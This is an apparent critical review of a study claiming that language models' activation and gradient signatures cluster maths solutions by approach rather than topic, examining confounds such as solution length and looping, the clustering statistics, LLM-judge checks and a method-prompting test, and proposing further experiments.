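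Solution length probably matters too. *LESS* (2024) reports that a gradient averaged over a text's tokens tends to be smaller for longer texts. If the gradients at different tokens were independent, the size of their average would fall with the square root of the number of tokens, so the average gradient for an 800-token solution would be half as large as for a 200-token one. Scaling the signature to unit norm wouldn't remove this effect, because it changes only the importance values rather than all the signature's numbers in the same proportion.

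The method has no standardising step either, so the modules with the largest values count most. Formatting may also matter where a module's output contains massive activations. If one newline in a 1,000-token solution has an activation 50 times as long as the others, it raises the RMS size by 87%.

Some solutions may be incomplete, because all the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and often makes small reasoning models repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that at low temperature (with little or no randomness in the choice of tokens), the smallest DeepSeek model in the maths study got stuck in a loop in 76% of its answers to problems from AIME, a hard school competition. They also found that most models looped more on harder problems.

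Looping should be rarer in the maths study, because many of its problems are much easier. But a looping solution can run to the limit of about 8,200 tokens, and the model assigns higher and higher probability to the repeated text, which should make the gradient very small. K-means could easily put such solutions in their own cluster. If the looping problems were all hard ones from several topics, that cluster would appear to cut across topics.

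The appendices contain a text baseline and two example clusters, but no comparison of the clusters with length, formatting, correctness or looping, so any of these four properties could still explain the clusters. Testing them would take little work, since anyone can produce the same solutions with the released code and data.

### Why so many fives?

In all 40 combinations, the k-means clusters had a higher silhouette score than each of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. Goudarzi and colleagues conclude from this that the clusters are real, but k-means would also score higher than random partitions on a single cloud of points.

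The silhouettes themselves range from 0.123 to 0.323, so the clusters overlap a lot, and the study has no baseline without clusters for comparison.

The chosen numbers of clusters also give reason for doubt. For MATH, the average *k* is exactly 5.00, so all eight models got five clusters, the lowest number allowed. Together with the averages for the other sources, this implies that at least 21 of the 40 combinations of model and source got five. In those cases, two, three or four clusters might well have scored higher.

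Suppose the signatures varied mainly with solution length. The silhouette might then have been highest at two clusters, and a minimum of five would force k-means to divide the solutions into narrower ranges of length. Solutions in each cluster would still have something in common. Short solutions to word problems, for example, often consist of a few multiplications and a sum.

### Topic in the signatures and in the text

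The main evidence that the clusters don't follow topic is that only 36.9% of them are topic-pure. Even that figure is too high, because GSM8K has a single topic label, which makes all 43 of its clusters topic-pure by definition. For this reason alone, about 19% of all clusters would be topic-pure even if the clustering were random. Without GSM8K, the share is 22%, and in the two competition sources it is 1 cluster out of 86.

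As a comparison, the researchers clustered the written solutions themselves, using weighted word counts and the same steps:

| Clustered by | Topic-pure clusters | ARI with topic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the solution | 81.8% | 0.38 |
| Signature | 36.9% | 0.10 |

GSM8K inflates the figure for words as well. It supplies at least 40 of the 225 text clusters, because each of the eight models has at least five. Without it, the figure is at most 78%, still far above the 22% for signatures. GSM8K lowers the ARI, however, because any clustering has an ARI of 0 with a single label. If the published values are plain averages over the 40 combinations, leaving out GSM8K would raise them to about 0.13 for signatures and 0.48 for words. The difference between the two methods is too large for GSM8K to explain.

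So the signatures match the topic labels much less closely than the wording does, and they aren't just a copy of the word counts. But this comparison covers only half of the researchers' conclusion that the text is organised by topic and the activations by approach, because they don't report how well the text clusters match approach. Clusters can match both. In DeepMind Mathematics, for instance, the topic label often determines which operations a solution needs, so text clusters that match topic would tend to match approach too. If problems in the same text cluster shared an approach as often as those in the same signature cluster, the activations would add nothing to what the text already shows about approach.

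### What the two judges saw

The 3,800 problems have no labels for approach, so the researchers used two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to judge whether the solutions in each cluster shared one. For each cluster, the models read the five solutions closest to its centre. A cluster passed if at least four of the five followed one specific approach that was narrower than the topic label or cut across several labels. Vague descriptions such as "algebraic manipulation" did not count.

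The two judges worked independently. Claude passed 185 of the 225 clusters (82%) and GPT passed 174 (77%). As controls, they also read 80 sets of five solutions picked at random from other clusters with the same model and source. Claude passed 6% of these sets and GPT passed 11%. Both judges found the clearest approaches in GSM8K.

A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, and it shows that solutions near the centre of a cluster resemble each other. But the controls don't show that the resemblance comes from approach, because they compare the most typical members of one cluster with a random mixture from several. Any clustering based on a visible property of the solutions would pass this comparison to some extent. Clustering by length, for example, would gather five short solutions around one centre, and these would probably share more steps than five random ones. Better controls would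 be the five most central solutions from clusters based on length, and the five most central from clusters based on words.

The judges also saw only five solutions from each cluster, less than 4% of the average cluster's 135. The result therefore describes the centres of the clusters, and we don't know how many of the other solutions follow the same approach.

One of the two published examples suggests that a passing label can be broad. The cluster comes from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and MATH, and its five central problems have four different topic labels. They include a pair of trigonometric equations, a cubic with three positive roots, and a sum of the reciprocals of digits. The shared approach is to turn the constraints into equations, eliminate variables and solve what remains. That describes much of competition mathematics, and it fits the digit problem poorly, since most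 of that solution is counting digits and checking divisibility. All five problems also look hard, so difficulty or solution length could explain the cluster equally well.

Another problem with concluding that approach matters more than topic is that the 37% and 82% figures can't be compared directly. The researchers measured topic over all the members of a cluster, using fixed labels. They measured approach over only the five most central members, using a label that the judge wrote after reading them, which is a much easier test to pass. Fixed labels for approach on all 3,800 problems would allow a fair comparison.

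### Asking for a different method

The third test is the most interesting because it holds the problem constant. The researchers picked 50 problems and wrote 280 prompts: the original wording of each problem, two paraphrases of each, and 130 versions that asked for a particular method. They clustered each model's 280 solutions, then calculated the percentage of problems for which the solutions using different requested methods fell into at least two clusters, and the percentage of paraphrases whose solutions fell into the same cluster as the solution to the original wording.

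A model passed if the first figure was at least 50% and the second at least 70%. Seven of the eight models passed. Mistral-7B failed because only 48% of its paraphrases stayed.

The two percentages can't be compared directly. A problem counts as split if any one of its requests is grouped apart from the others, so more requests mean more chances of a split, whereas each paraphrase counts separately. We can correct for this by estimating how often problems would split if requests affected the signature only as much as a paraphrase does.

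In Qwen2.5-14B, a paraphrase stays in the original's cluster 78% of the time. Assume that each request also stays with a probability of 78%, and that the requests for a problem move independently of each other. Two requests then both stay with a probability of 0.78², or 61%, so they split at most 39% of the time. Three requests split at most 1 − 0.78³, or 53%, of the time. In general,

chance of a split from wording alone ≤ 1 − *s*ⁿ

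where *s* is the share of paraphrases that stay and *n* is the number of requests. It is an upper limit because requests that leave the original cluster may all end up in the same new one.

| Model | Paraphrases that stay | Limit for two requests | Limit for three requests | Observed splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 48% | 63% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 29% | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78% | 39% | 53% | 60% |
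| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 76% | 42% | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 70% | 51% | 66% | 84% |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B | 72% | 48% | 63% | 78% |
| Ministral-8B | 82% | 33% | 45% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 77% | 89% | 96% |

The 130 requests average 2.6 per problem. If 20 problems had two requests and 30 had three, the combined limit for Qwen2.5-14B would be 47%, compared with 60% observed. With only 50 problems, the observed rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so this gap is less than two standard errors. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the combined limit is 57% and the observed rate is 64%, a gap of about one standard error. The gap is clearest for Ministral-8B, with a limit of 40% and an observed rate of 94%.

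These limits depend on the independence assumption, which may be wrong. If some problems lie near a boundary between clusters, their requests will tend to move together, and wording noise will split fewer problems. In the worst case, where the requests for a problem never move at the same time, the limits for Qwen2.5-14B rise to 44% and 66%.

The calculation also treats the original wording as a fixed centre from which each request departs separately. If the original is instead treated like any other wording, any two wordings disagree 22% of the time. Three wordings then fail to agree at most 33% of the time, because each failure splits at least two of the three pairs. Wording noise would then explain at most about half of the splits in Qwen2.5-14B, whereas with the fixed centre it could explain more than three quarters.

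However, a request for a method changes the prompt more than a paraphrase does, so it might cause more noise. All eight observed rates are above the three-request limit, which is some evidence that the requests do more than reword the problem. In Ministral-8B, wording noise as large as that from paraphrases can't explain the result under any of these assumptions.

Even there, a signature that measured only length could pass the test, because asking for another method also changes how long the solution is.

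In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) trained an extra variable to control which strategy a model uses. Under their stricter requirement, changing the variable should change the strategy on a given problem, and the same value should produce the same strategy on other problems. The maths study tests only the equivalent of the first condition. It doesn't check whether a request to list cases puts the coin problem and the whole-number rectangles in the same cluster, as it would if activations grouped by approach.

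Altabaa and Lafferty trained one variable on six kinds of task, such as sorting and finding a path through a grid. The same value could stand for different strategies in different tasks. The strategies were separable within each task but not across all six together.

### Evidence from other studies

Altabaa and Lafferty also found that, before they trained the extra variable, a simple probe could often identify the strategy from the model's ordinary activations. So activations can contain information about strategy, at least in models trained on artificial tasks where each strategy leaves a recognisable trace in the text. But a successful probe doesn't show that the activations would group by strategy.

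An earlier study partly contradicts the maths result. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, had GPT-5 write out 30 logical arguments on 20 topics and in four languages, so that logic, topic and language varied separately. They ran the texts through six Qwen and Llama models and averaged the final-layer activations over each step of an argument. Then they compared the averages themselves, and also the changes from one step to the next. In Llama 3 8B, the average cosine similarities were:

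| Texts that share | Averages | Changes between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Topic | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Language | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Mean pooling groups the texts mainly by language, and by topic very slightly more than by logic. The changes in activations from one step to the next group them by logic instead. All six models show this pattern. In one of the Qwen models, shuffling the steps reduced the similarity of these changes for texts with the same logic from 0.17 to 0.02, while the similarity of the mean-pooled activations stayed about the same.

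The study shows that the answer to "topic or procedure?" can change with the readout even when the texts, models and layer stay the same. It doesn't refute Goudarzi and colleagues, because its texts were not the models' own solutions. The result for logic also needs a text baseline. All the versions of an argument come from one template, so words such as "if", "suppose" and "therefore" probably appear at the same steps, and these alone could make the changes similar.

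Goudarzi and colleagues' October 2026 training study more consistently supports method over topic. Training on the same method beat training on the same topic in all 40 comparisons of model and target, by 0.8 to 35.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, training on the same topic with the other method lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points in one set of problems and 11.7 in the other.

This is strong evidence that method matters more than topic when choosing training examples of this kind, which was one of the September study's practical conclusions. It provides little evidence about how activations group. Part of the advantage may come from wording, because the models trained on written solutions, and solutions that use the same method may share phrases and steps. The researchers compared only the wording of the problem statements.

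### What would settle it

The evidence supports part of the September claim. The signatures match topic labels far less than the text does, central members of a cluster resemble each other, and in some models a request for another method changes the signature much more than a paraphrase does. The evidence doesn't show that the clusters are separate groups, or that they follow approach rather than length, style or difficulty. The general statement that models organise mathematics by approach and not topic is much broader than the evidence supports, because the signature ignores the direction of every activation.

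Several checks need only the existing solutions. The researchers could report how closely the clusters match length, correctness and looping. They could repeat the clustering with *k* starting at 2, and also run it on simulated data without clusters. They could show the judges central solutions from the text clusters and from clusters based on length. For the prompting test, they could compare how often a single request and a single paraphrase produce a solution outside the original cluster.

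The most informative new run would use the crossed problems from the October study, particularly the set that combines number theory and geometry with two methods: counting the complement (everything that does not meet the condition) and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two). The topics in the other crossed set, probability and combinatorics, are so closely related that a weak grouping by topic would mean little.

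Each of the eight models would solve these 800 problems, and independent labellers would record the method used in each solution. The researchers would then take solutions of similar length and cluster them separately by their signatures, their averaged activations and their words. They would use ARI to measure how closely each clustering matches the topic labels and the method labels.

The claim would have good support for these topics and methods if the signatures and the averaged activations both matched method better than they matched topic, and better than the words matched method. If only the signatures met both conditions, the claim would be about the sizes of activations and gradients. If the words matched method just as well, the clusters would add nothing to what the written solutions already show.
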